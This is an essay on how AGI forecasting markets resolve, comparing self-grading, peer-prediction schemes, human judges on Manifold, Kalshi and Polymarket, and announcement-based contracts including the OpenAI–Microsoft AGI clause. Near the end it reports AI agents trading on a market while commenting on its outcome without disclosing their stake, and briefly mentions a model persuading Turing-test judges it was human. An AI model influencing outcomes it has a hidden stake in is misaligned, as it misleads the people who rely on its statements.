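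One of Toews's predictions for 2026 was that people would talk less about AGI, including at cocktail parties and around the watercooler. Nobody measures this, so it's hard to think of a better resolver than Toews, who knows what he meant. When a trader asked for the resolution criteria of Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, another answered, "his personal judgment". That means traders have to forecast Toews's own view of whether the prediction came true. The market stood at 63% in February 2026.

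### Choosing both the forecast and the outcome

The main objection to the rule is that someone who chooses both the probability and the outcome can always get a perfect score.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to AGI by 2030. When the date comes, she can record a yes, for a Brier score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, or a no, for (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. She could have guaranteed a perfect score of 0 by forecasting 100% and recording yes, or by forecasting 0% and recording no. This takes no knowledge of AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot can have the same perfect record as the best-informed researcher, so their records don't help us decide which of them to listen to.

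A proper scoring rule can't fix this, because it rewards honest probabilities only when the forecaster can't affect the outcome, and here she decides it.

A forecaster who grades her own forecast can misgrade it without meaning to cheat. AGI has no sharp boundary, so if she has said 90% in public, she can easily misremember her definition as one that the latest system meets. Cotra resisted that temptation, but a site that paid prizes for self-graded accuracy would soon attract people who gave in to it.

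The objection applies much less to the accountant. She isn't trying to impress anyone, and a perfect score won't help her if she retrains for the wrong job. The objection therefore rules out self-graded forecasts as proof of skill, but people can still use them for private planning mostly as before.

### When a group votes

Taking the decision away from any one person seems like an obvious fix. Suppose the 101 members of a forecasting club vote on the closing date on whether AGI has arrived. The majority decides, and everyone who voted with the majority earns a point.

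A member who thinks AGI hasn't arrived, but expects most of the others to vote yes, now does best to vote yes. Everyone else has the same incentive, so they all guess each other's votes. A unanimous yes and a unanimous no are both stable, whatever AI can actually do, because a single member who switches is outvoted 100 to 1 and loses her point. A newspaper headline could be enough to decide which result occurs, if every member expects the others to have read it. Forecasts made before the vote get worse too, because members who want a good score will predict the vote rather than the technology.

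The economist Niklas Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of paying people for answers that nobody can check. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), he argues that paying for agreement creates a disguised game of guessing what others will answer. In his example, a player labels a picture of a lynx and earns a reward if her label matches a stranger's. Even if she knows it's an Iberian lynx, she does better to write "lynx", because the stranger probably won't know. In the club, a member who had found a serious weakness in a new AI system would have the same reason to keep quiet about it.

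Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers received a private signal and were paid according to how their report compared with another worker's. Over many rounds, they settled on false reports that paid better than true ones. A comparison group that received a fixed fee was more truthful. The difference would probably be smaller for hard forecasts, because colluding was easy in the experiment and honest reporting took no effort, whereas a fixed fee gives forecasters no reason to do the research.

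### Prelec's truth serum

Researchers have looked for ways to pay people for honest opinions without rewarding conformity. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the best-known method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each member of the group answers "Is AGI here?" and "What share of the group will say yes?"

An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group guessed:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / average guess of that share)

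Suppose 40% of the members say that AGI is here, and the average guess was 25%. Everyone who said yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% said no, against an average guess of 75%, so each of them earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Yes is the minority answer and still pays better, which could never happen in the club's vote. (Prelec uses a geometric average, so these figures are exact if every member guessed 25%.)

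Members also earn a score for their guess, which is highest when the guess matches the actual shares. In the example, a guess of 25% subtracts about 0.05 from a member's total, leaving 0.42 for yes and −0.28 for no.

Honesty is rewarded because each person's opinion is some evidence of what the group thinks. A member who thinks AGI is here takes her opinion as a small sign that others think so too. She therefore expects more yes answers than her opponents do, and she expects their low guesses to lower the average guess. So she thinks yes will probably be more common than the group predicts. Someone who thinks AGI isn't here can reason the same way about no.

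The argument assumes a large group of honest people who start with the same expectations about one another. It also assumes that any two members with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. Lehmann points out that in real data, people's starting expectations often differ widely, as they surely would for AGI. If an engineer and a retired teacher both believe AGI is here, but the engineer's colleagues all say so and the teacher reached that view alone, they would give the same answer to Prelec's first question and very different answers to his second.

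The truth serum doesn't remove the stable lies either. If every member says yes and guesses that 100% will say yes, each scores ln(1/1) = 0. When the two scores count equally, an honest group also averages 0, so colluding doesn't lower the members' average score.

Experiments with the truth serum have produced encouraging results, but perhaps not because of the formula. Hardly anyone can follow it, so researchers usually tell people that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people who were asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%. Those who were told that honesty would earn them more said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. But the assurance might have had the same effect even if it were false. In another of their experiments, people received no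 such assurance and only saw their scores as they went along. Their answers also became more accurate, which is better evidence for the formula.

### Reciprocal scoring

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a method that is easier to explain. The organizer randomly divides forecasters into groups, and each person forecasts separately. The organizer then pays members of a group more the closer their group's median forecast is to another group's.

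This method still rewards agreement, but with a crowd's median instead of one stranger's answer, and the median is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. If forecasters expect the other group to be honest and well informed, their best guess at its median is also their best guess at the truth. The method also requires that the two groups can't coordinate, and assigning forecasters to groups at random makes coordination harder.

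Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each did ten forecasting tasks. Some received no reward for accuracy, some were paid according to a proper scoring rule, and some were told that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent track records. Those predicting superforecasters' forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no accuracy reward. They were almost as accurate as those paid by the proper scoring rule, and spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

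Lehmann finds these results very promising but notes that the test was easier than the proposed use would be. In the test, ordinary people tried to match experts they had good reason to trust, whereas the proposal would have forecasters try to match a group much like their own. Skilled forecasters matched with their peers might find it easier to collude, or might keep quiet about anything they didn't expect the other group to know.

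On a question about AGI, reciprocal scoring would also remove much of the own-view rule's appeal, because the accountant would score better by forecasting whatever the other group means by AGI than by forecasting a machine that could do her job.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can resolve without the outcome ever being known. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, and the last forecast is used in place of the true outcome. If the probability of closing is 1 in 100, the market receives 100 forecasts on average, and nobody knows in advance which will be the last.

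Each forecaster earns money for moving the market toward that last forecast. If *r* is the last forecast, *q* is hers and *p* is the one just before hers, she receives:

payment = *r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose the market stands at 30% and she moves it to 50%. If the final forecast is 60%, she earns about 0.17. If it is 30%, she loses about 0.08. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, since ln(1) is 0, so a crowd can't make money by repeating one number. This is an improvement on the club's vote.

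The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead. Without the flat fee, someone near the end could exaggerate, sway the person after her and collect a reward for predicting a result she had influenced. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a limit on her influence that shrinks exponentially with the number of later forecasters who have information of their own. For example, if each forecaster has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, her influence on the last forecast stays below one percentage point once fifty others have followed her.

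They prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The proof has five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- All the forecasters begin with the same beliefs and differ only in the clues they receive.
- Different clues lead to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
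- The clues are independent of each other, given the true answer.
- No clue is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

The fourth assumption looks the least realistic for AGI. People who follow AI read the same benchmark results and watch the same demonstrations, so a hundred forecasts may contain only a handful of separate clues. The proof also assumes that all the clues are about one true answer, but if Brockman and Legg both took part, each using his own definition of AGI, there would be two true answers.

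Lehmann advises against using any of the methods he reviews yet, whether in science, policy or business, because there is little evidence that they work. When someone can eventually check the answer, he prefers an ordinary proper scoring rule.

### Honest opinions can be wrong

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, it would show only what people sincerely think, which can be wrong. The judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test had no reason to lie, but GPT-4.5, when prompted to adopt a persona, convinced them it was human more often than not.

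Comparing opinions with each other can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. According to Todd, over the 18 months to October 2026 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than AI experts did, and even the experts underestimated it. Anyone paid to match the superforecasters during that time would have earned the most by underestimating progress as much as they did. A self-settling market would have the same problem if a misleading demonstration fooled most of its participants. The last forecaster would be fooled too, and the market would pay whoever believed the demonstration first.

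The accountant can also be wrong about her own question. Suppose she tries the office system for a month, finds that it keeps her clients' books without a mistake, and records that AGI has arrived. A year later, she learns that the system misses any fraud a client has carefully hidden, and catching such fraud was always part of the job she had in mind. Her yes was sincere, and nobody had a better right to give it, but it was wrong by her own definition.

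## The case for letting a judge decide

A forecasting site needs one outcome for all its users, and a judge can supply it. An accountant assessing an AI system for herself doesn't have this need, because a mistake would mislead only her.

The best reason to have a judge is that people who write tests can't foresee what AI systems will be like. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* points out that people once presumed a machine would need AGI to play chess like a grandmaster. If a question writer in 1990 had made chess the test, the question might have resolved yes in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Any sensible judge would have seen that Deep Blue could only play chess. A judge can also excuse a failure that has nothing to do with intelligence, such as losing a Turing test by admitting to being an AI.

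Literal criteria can produce wrong resolutions even on simpler subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, with criteria that relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the question closed, the institute's map wrongly showed the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the question yes. The institute later called the update "unapproved". a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a milder case in which traders correctly bet that a US government shutdown would end on November 12, but lost because a government website didn't show the change until the 13th. A judge free to consider what had really happened could have resolved both questions correctly.

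The law allows the same kind of judgment. Legislators ban reckless driving without listing every reckless thing a driver might do, and courts decide the hard cases.

### Who decides on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

On Manifold, the judge is usually the question's author, who may also bet. James Grugett, a co-founder of the site, recalls that nearly everyone the founders told at first thought the idea was crazy. He admits that some authors make mistakes or act in bad faith, but he thinks the system largely works. Traders who object can argue in the comments, and moderators take over if an author disappears.

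Kalshi's staff decide the outcomes of its contracts. According to Shepstone's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, traders can ask the exchange to settle a contract, but they can't formally appeal its decision. Under the rulebook that Kalshi (2024) filed with its regulator, an Outcome Review Committee can make a binding decision when the outcome is unclear, but only Kalshi can start a review. Kalshi can also settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that a March 2026 amendment lets the committee set a fair value if the person a contract is about dies.

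Polymarket's procedure is more elaborate. Its staff decide outcomes on the American version of the site, but on the international version anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's guide, others then have two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. After a first dispute, someone makes a new proposal. If that is also disputed, the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA have a day or two to debate the question and about two more days to vote on it. Shepstone estimates that 98.5% of markets resolve without a vote.

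UMA holders vote in proportion to the tokens they commit, and the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority, as in the forecasting club. Astral Codex Ten argues that the truth is usually the easiest answer to coordinate on, and that holders also want to protect the value of their tokens, which depends on people trusting the votes. This works well for a football score, but less well when honest people disagree about what a word means. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. Voters would probably find it even harder to agree on whether an AI's intelligence is "general".

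Large holders can also sway a vote. All the UMA in circulation was worth about $44 million in early 2026, so a majority would have cost about $22 million at the market price, while Polymarket held about $330 million. Actually buying a majority would cost more, because the purchases would push up the price and the tokens might become worthless after a stolen vote. But if few holders vote, someone can win with less than half of all the tokens. In March 2025, a question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States resolved yes although nobody had confirmed a deal. Shepstone reports that a single holder had cast about a quarter of the votes.

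Polymarket's staff also have a good deal of influence. They can publish clarifications, and by one count UMA voters have never overturned one. In the minerals case, an employee recommended resolving the market to no with two minutes left, too late for voters to change their votes. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to yes, apparently to preserve its record of always siding with the winning outcome.

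Different judges can watch the same event and reach different decisions. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage and seemed to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi found the outcome unclear and paid 26 cents for each yes share and 74 cents for each no share. Polymarket paid a full dollar for each yes share. The two sites could easily disagree in the same way about a demonstration of AGI.

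### An author who left

RemNi's markets show what can happen when a question depends on one person's judgment. RemNi opened about two dozen, for years up to 2048, all with the same loose description of AGI. When traders asked for criteria, RemNi hadn't found a list that seemed right. In a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi said the plan was to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means, and to write a list if no suitable one turned up, but RemNi never added one to the description.

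Around mid-March 2025, moderator Daniel Reeves announced that RemNi had deleted the account. Reeves writes the newsletter *AGI Friday* and created the "specific year" market. He asked traders whether the series should copy *AGI When?*, the Turing test market behind the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page.

Many traders disliked the idea. On *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader had bet heavily because the market didn't use a Turing test, and assumed it would resolve yes only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another argued that judges who know AI's weaknesses well would ask so many trick questions that many people would fail too. A third asked why anything had to change just because the author had left. Reeves replied that nobody wanted to change the criteria, but someone had to work out what phrases like "learns quickly" meant.

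He then suggested the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. This was more popular, though traders disagreed about whether such a worker could learn from experience, as RemNi's description requires. Cancelling the markets would have ended the argument, but another trader opposed that because people who had already sold at a profit would have to give the money back years later.

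On November 2, 2025, a moderator called Stralor tied the whole series to Reeves's "specific year" market. If that market resolves no for a given year and every earlier one, RemNi's market for that year also resolves no. If it resolves yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", and Stralor's edit links to a comment with guidance on what a yes might look like. A yes in Reeves's market is therefore necessary for a yes in RemNi's, but not sufficient:

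chance of yes in RemNi's market = chance of yes in Reeves's market × chance that the moderators then agree

If traders put the first chance at 20% and the second at 80%, a share in RemNi's market is worth 16 cents on the dollar.

The "before 2026" market was at 1.1% the day before the edit. It evidently didn't resolve yes, because AGI before 2026 would also be AGI before 2027, and the "before 2027" market was still trading at 3% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% that month, and its *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29% in April.

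The edit gave the series a judge again, but it made hundreds of traders depend on another individual. RemNi's disappearance wasn't unusual. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, the creator promised to poll users every January and let the majority decide, so that the definition would be whatever people then meant by the term. The creator later went on hiatus, and a trader had to ask whether it was time for the 2024 poll. Creators could avoid much of this trouble by naming a successor when they open a market, and Metaculus avoids it by having its administrators resolve every public question.

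### A standard that moves

Reeves wanted a market that wouldn't "accidentally resolve YES on a technicality". He asked only about human-level intelligence in mental work, not robotics. An AI system didn't have to be available to the public to count. He would be slow to believe a company's claim to have built AGI. A system that was both slower and more expensive than a human wouldn't count.

Because he hadn't settled on a definition when the market opened, he told people not to trade until they had asked questions and were satisfied with the answers, but some traded anyway.

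In an early version of the FAQ on Manifold, passing a long adversarial Turing test was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a yes. A user called Primer objected, like the traders on *AGI When?*, that such a test rewards deception. Reeves suggested telling the human participants to pose as machines, so that a system could admit to being an AI without giving itself away. Primer replied that nobody would ever run such a test. Another user thought that even a system capable of ruling the world would probably fail, because determined judges can always find something that reveals it as an AI. Reeves relented, and in the later FAQ a Turing test is neither necessary nor sufficient.

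In early April 2025, he proposed that AGI would have arrived when anyone hiring a remote worker preferred an AI to a human, leaving aside legal, ethical and public relations reasons. An employer could still get better work from a rare, very expensive superstar, or save money by hiring someone barely literate, but the AI would be the better choice for almost everything in between. A week later, he favored the Google DeepMind researchers' scale of AGI levels and had only to choose between "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso". These levels mean matching at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, so the choice could easily move the date by years.

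Someone who bought shares under the first FAQ could end up with shares that depended on a different question. They could sell, but might take a loss if the change had already moved the price. Primer proposed using the first market as a draft, cancelling it once the criteria were ready, and opening a new one, perhaps with someone else in charge. Reeves thought that would be worse, since people could wait until they liked the criteria.

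Primer's plan seems fairer to traders, but Reeves was right to keep revising. The first FAQ contained a mistake, and fixing it early did less harm than enforcing it in 2030 would have. Stated tests can change as well, as the different copies of Barnett's criteria show. But a judge's standard can also change without anyone editing the text. People's idea of AGI has become more demanding as machines have improved, and the judge's idea may change with it. A judge could limit this drift by describing a few imaginary systems when the market opens and recording which would count as AGI.

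### Betting and judging

Reeves also bets openly in the market he will resolve, and says betting is most of his reason for creating markets. One trader sold a small position because, even with good criteria, "there will likely be judgement calls". Another thought a market's author shouldn't trade in it at all when it is this subjective.

In reply, Reeves asked traders to imagine a market run by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Reeves wouldn't mind Alexander betting in it, because he trusts Alexander not to cheat and expects him to listen if he makes a mistake. More broadly, Reeves claims that trust in a market's author matters more than whether the author has a stake. He would rather bet in a market whose author trades but explains every decision than in one whose author doesn't trade and writes vague criteria. He promised to hear good-faith objections and to give the final decision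 to someone else if necessary, though he conceded that traders would have to trust him to judge when it was necessary.

A conflict of interest can distort a judge's decision in either direction. Reeves thinks that Alexander would, if anything, lean against his own bets for fear of seeming unfair. Reeves did so himself with RemNi's markets, where he was betting heavily on no. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test, which would have favored his bets, so he leaned toward the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias. That was honorable, but a judge who picks a standard to look fair may still pick the wrong one.

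Grugett's simpler answer to bad judges is to "vote with your feet" and stop betting in their markets. This should work when an author settles many short questions, since an unfair decision this month loses them traders next month. It protects traders much less in AGI markets, because the author may decide only one, ten years after it opened, and by then may no longer care what Manifold's users think.

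Authors can easily remove the conflict by not betting or by letting someone else decide, as in the markets on Rob Toews's predictions. Reeves told Primer that the outcome couldn't rest on his judgment alone, because then he couldn't bet.

### When the experts have to agree

The creator of Manifold's market about "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 would resolve it yes only if he believed a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He would use common sense to decide whether they did. The market's description linked to Metaculus' four tests, but he didn't intend to apply them strictly. The trader who bet 500 on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* may therefore have been betting on a requirement that the creator didn't mean to enforce.

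The author mostly expected AI to reach weak AGI in time, but he bet on no because he doubted that the experts would recognize it. He was betting that his market would resolve no when, by his own standard, it should resolve yes. The market stood at 29% in March 2025, and he planned to resolve it on January 1, 2026.

The trader who had called industry experts biased had the opposite worry, that they would be too quick to recognize AGI, and he compared relying on them to asking car salesmen how good a car is. The same majority can't be both too slow and too quick, so at most one of these two men can be right about it. But the question doesn't specify which experts count, and its author could get a different majority by asking people at AI companies than by asking university researchers.

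At the start of 2026, experts had no obvious consensus on whether AGI existed. Google DeepMind's researchers thought AI hadn't reached their "competent" level. On February 2, Nature published an article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, and a trader posted it on RemNi's "before 2027" market. Requiring experts to agree protects traders from a resolution based on one eccentric author's view, but it makes a No resolution likely while experts are divided.

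### Pricing the judge's temperament

When a judge decides how a market resolves, traders also bet on how the judge will rule. In spring 2025, the price of RemNi's "before 2027" market fell. One trader suggested that people had realized moderators would now decide, and that the moderators would be "predictably more conservative". Another thought that excitement about OpenAI's o3 model had faded. If the first trader was right, the price fell without anyone changing their mind about AI.

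Suppose a trader thinks AGI, as she understands it, has a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it does, she expects a cautious judge to recognize it 60% of the time. If it doesn't, she still sees a 2% chance that the judge will be fooled. For her, the chance of a yes is:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.194

The forecaster should pay about 19 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the question resolves Yes. Anyone who takes that price as her probability of AGI will underestimate it by 11 percentage points.

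Traders could correct for this if they knew the judge well enough. A judge who has explained dozens of decisions about AI is easier to predict than RemNi was, and publishing verdicts on imaginary systems would help too. Reeves also suggested opening a market on whether his AGI market and one by Primer would resolve differently. Its price would show how much of the risk came from the judges, and traders could use it to insure against a bad decision.

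### Panels and AI judges

Some forecasters favor resolution councils for questions that no measurement can settle, because a group should be harder to bribe than the question's author and less likely to disappear. The council can do a small research project and publish its best estimate. The author can also name a single outsider as the judge, as one Manifold question does with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

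Whoever chooses the panel for an AGI question may also be choosing the outcome. On a panel of Greg Brockman, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis in September 2026, Brockman would probably have voted yes and the other two no. If Blaise Agüera y Arcas had replaced Hassabis, the panel would probably have voted two to one for yes, with no change in any AI system. The question's author could reduce this effect by resolving the question to the share of the panel that votes yes, so that a two-to-one vote for yes pays 67 cents, but the choice of members would still affect the result.

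AI models can already judge markets, at least small ones. In a Manifold market about progress toward an AI "singularity", an AI model searches the web, clarifies the criteria and resolves the options. Users have asked, for example, what counts as announcing AGI. They can type a command to have the model check the evidence, and anyone who does so in bad faith can be blocked for a week. a16z crypto, the blog of an investment firm, proposes combining language models with cryptocurrency technology so that resolutions would be very hard to manipulate. Astral Codex Ten likes the more modest idea of having models write the rules, since they can list pages of unlikely cases that people would find tedious to write.

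An AI judge doesn't get tired or delete its account. If the model and its instructions are public, traders can test it on hypothetical cases before they bet. The author can also instruct it to interpret "AGI" as people understood it when the market opened. But companies retire models after a year or two, and a replacement may judge differently. Fable and Sol disagreed even about whether an AI had organized a child's birthday party. The company that announces AGI may also be the one that trained the judge.

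Models can also have a stake in the outcome. In February 2026, three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were trading on Manifold under the name CalibratedGhosts. They commented on RemNi's "before 2027" market that they were not AGI, because they lost their working memory whenever their context window filled up and had to reconstruct it from notes. They presented themselves as evidence that AGI before 2027 was unlikely. Their point about memory is good, but a human trader who posted such a comment would have to disclose any bet on no.

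### The office system before a judge

The hypothetical office system would do much better with a judge than on Metaculus' lists. Reeves leaves out physical work, so its lack of a body wouldn't matter, and its honesty wouldn't count against it. Its work might be good enough if he chose the "competent" level, provided it also did well at mental tasks outside the office, but it would probably fall short of "expert". It also wouldn't count if it cost more than an employee and worked more slowly.

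If Reeves said yes, RemNi's markets would still be undecided, because the moderators would have to judge whether the system learned quickly and from experience, as RemNi's description requires. A system might take over a company's accounts on its first morning but, a year later, still have to look up the same client's unusual tax arrangements every time. A moderator who cared about the work it could do would be inclined to say yes, while one who kept closely to the description would say no.

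The timing of the ruling also matters. A judge who ruled after a month's trial, as the accountant did, would probably have missed the same weakness with hidden fraud, and the mistake would have affected every trader in the market. Waiting a year would avoid this, but traders would have to leave their money in the market that long.

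## The case for letting an announcement decide

Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a company has announced AGI, while a judge may need a year to find out what the company's system can do. A press release has a date and exact words, so traders who disagree about AI can still agree that it was issued. An exchange that holds customers' money needs outcomes the losers will accept, which is probably why the main AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on announcements.

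An announcement shows only that somebody at a company believed it had built AGI, or wanted others to believe so. Everyone can observe the announcement, but its claim may still be wrong.

### What counts as an announcement

A contract's title can hide this difference. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the American regulator of such exchanges, lists a Kalshi contract named "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts in its app, shows customers what appears to be the same contract under the title *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* The rule still concerns a claim, but someone who reads only the app's title will mistake the price for a forecast of when OpenAI will achieve AGI.

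The wording also varies between contracts. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows the rules and trades of a Polymarket contract that ran to the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* is based on a "low-confidence prediction" from the podcast *Hard Fork*. The table compares these two with Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI and on any company.

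| Contract | What has to happen | Where the resolver looks | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Polymarket, OpenAI in 2025** | OpenAI or "an official representative" announces "that it has created an artificial general intelligence" | OpenAI, and also "a consensus of credible reporting" | 0.1% in the last trades |
| **Manifold, OpenAI in 2025** | OpenAI or "a top OpenAI executive" claims to have achieved AGI | Not specified | 15% after one large bet on no |
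| **Kalshi, OpenAI** | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" | OpenAI only | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| **Kalshi, any company** | A company "officially announces that it has achieved" AGI | The company, securities filings and 19 news organizations | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 (June 2026) |

Kalshi's "any company" contract has the strictest wording. According to Solflare's copy of the rules, the announcement must state explicitly that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The contract would therefore stay open if a company announced an "AGI-level" system, but would resolve Yes if the company called the same system "AGI" a week later. A private company counts only if at least two of the listed news organizations have covered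 its finances or profile, which should keep out hoaxes but not exaggerated claims from well-funded startups.

No one who bet on an announcement in 2025 won. About 1,000 people traded $358,000 worth of Polymarket's contract, and by the end a yes share cost a tenth of a cent. RyanBeck (2024) posted a similar question on Metaculus, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, and in November 2025 its 371 forecasters gave it a 1% chance of resolving yes. A copy that Metaculus ran in an AI forecasting tournament resolved no. The lack of an announcement was easy to establish, whatever anyone thought of the year's models. Matuschak, who had called GPT-4 a weak AGI when it was new, could fairly call the result a false no.

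Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed Polymarket's contract at 12%. The price had hardly moved although only seven months remained, so traders must have raised their estimate of the chance of an announcement in any given month from about 1.2% to about 1.8%.

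### Working back from a price to AGI

Suppose a reader wants to turn that 12% into the chance that OpenAI will have built AGI, as she understands it, before 2027. She has to guess how likely the company is to announce AGI if it has built such a system, and how likely it is to announce AGI if it hasn't. If she puts these at 50% and 2%, then:

chance of AGI = (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) ≈ 21%

If she decides that OpenAI is more eager for publicity and raises the second guess from 2% to 10%, her estimate of the probability of AGI falls by three quarters, to 5%. The whole drop comes from her changed view of how much the company likes publicity.

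Some people don't need to make this conversion, because the announcement itself is what affects them. Until April 2026, Microsoft was in that position.

### The clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI existed, so the lawyers had to decide how to tell when it did. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts over the next seven years.

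The original contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The charter's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" without specifying how to count valuable work or how much better than people the system must be.

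In 2023 the companies agreed on something closer to a stated test, under which AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits it could owe its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can work with that figure, but it measures earning power. A narrow system might therefore pass by selling enough advertising, while one that was brilliant at science might fail if its owner gave its discoveries away.

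In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would declare AGI and an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. An outsider could therefore hardly have forecast its verdict.

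The arrangement lasted about six months. On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft explained that the agreement gives it a non-exclusive license through 2032 and that OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September, when he told reporters that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger.

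While the clause was in force, declaring AGI early could have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. By 2025 the two companies had agreed that a declaration by OpenAI would not be enough on its own. A trader on Kalshi does rely on OpenAI's declaration alone, but she is in a safer position than Microsoft was, because she loses no rights if the company exaggerates and can buy Yes if she expects it to.

The clause may also have affected what OpenAI's executives were willing to say. One trader on Manifold's 2025 market thought OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until it had made $100 billion in profit, which he expected to take years. Another correctly replied that the company only had to claim AGI for the market to resolve yes. Still, lawyers will ask executives not to use a word lightly if it could end a partner's rights, and after April they had less reason to ask. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI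 era about four months later. The timing doesn't prove that the clause had held executives back, since GPT-6 Astra was also a much better model than its predecessors.

### Who declared AGI in 2026

Several people and organizations stated in 2026 that AGI or human-level AI already existed, but most of their statements would not have triggered any of these contracts. Academics argued in Nature in February that AI had reached human-level intelligence. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which has invested in OpenAI, announced AGI in an essay, and Forrester, which sells companies advice about technology, made its claim in a September post. None of them spoke for a company that had built such AI, so their statements would not count under an announcement rule even if they were right. They also had something to gain, though that doesn't make them wrong. Sequoia profits if others share its enthusiasm,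 Forrester profits if clients feel they need guidance, and academics at least gain attention from a bold claim.

Jensen Huang comes closer. He runs one of the world's largest companies, and he used the exact words "AGI has arrived". But he credited OpenAI's model, according to Kanchwala's description of his X post in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Kalshi's "any company" contract requires a company to announce that *it* has achieved AGI, and Huang didn't claim that Nvidia had. He doesn't represent OpenAI either, and Newsradio 600 KOGO noted in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) that OpenAI had not confirmed his claim. Huang also has an obvious interest in making the claim, because customers who believe that Nvidia's chips produced AGI will want more of them. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell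 (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra are the hard case. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler quotes him. According to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), he suggested that people looking back in a few years might decide that AGI had arrived at about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

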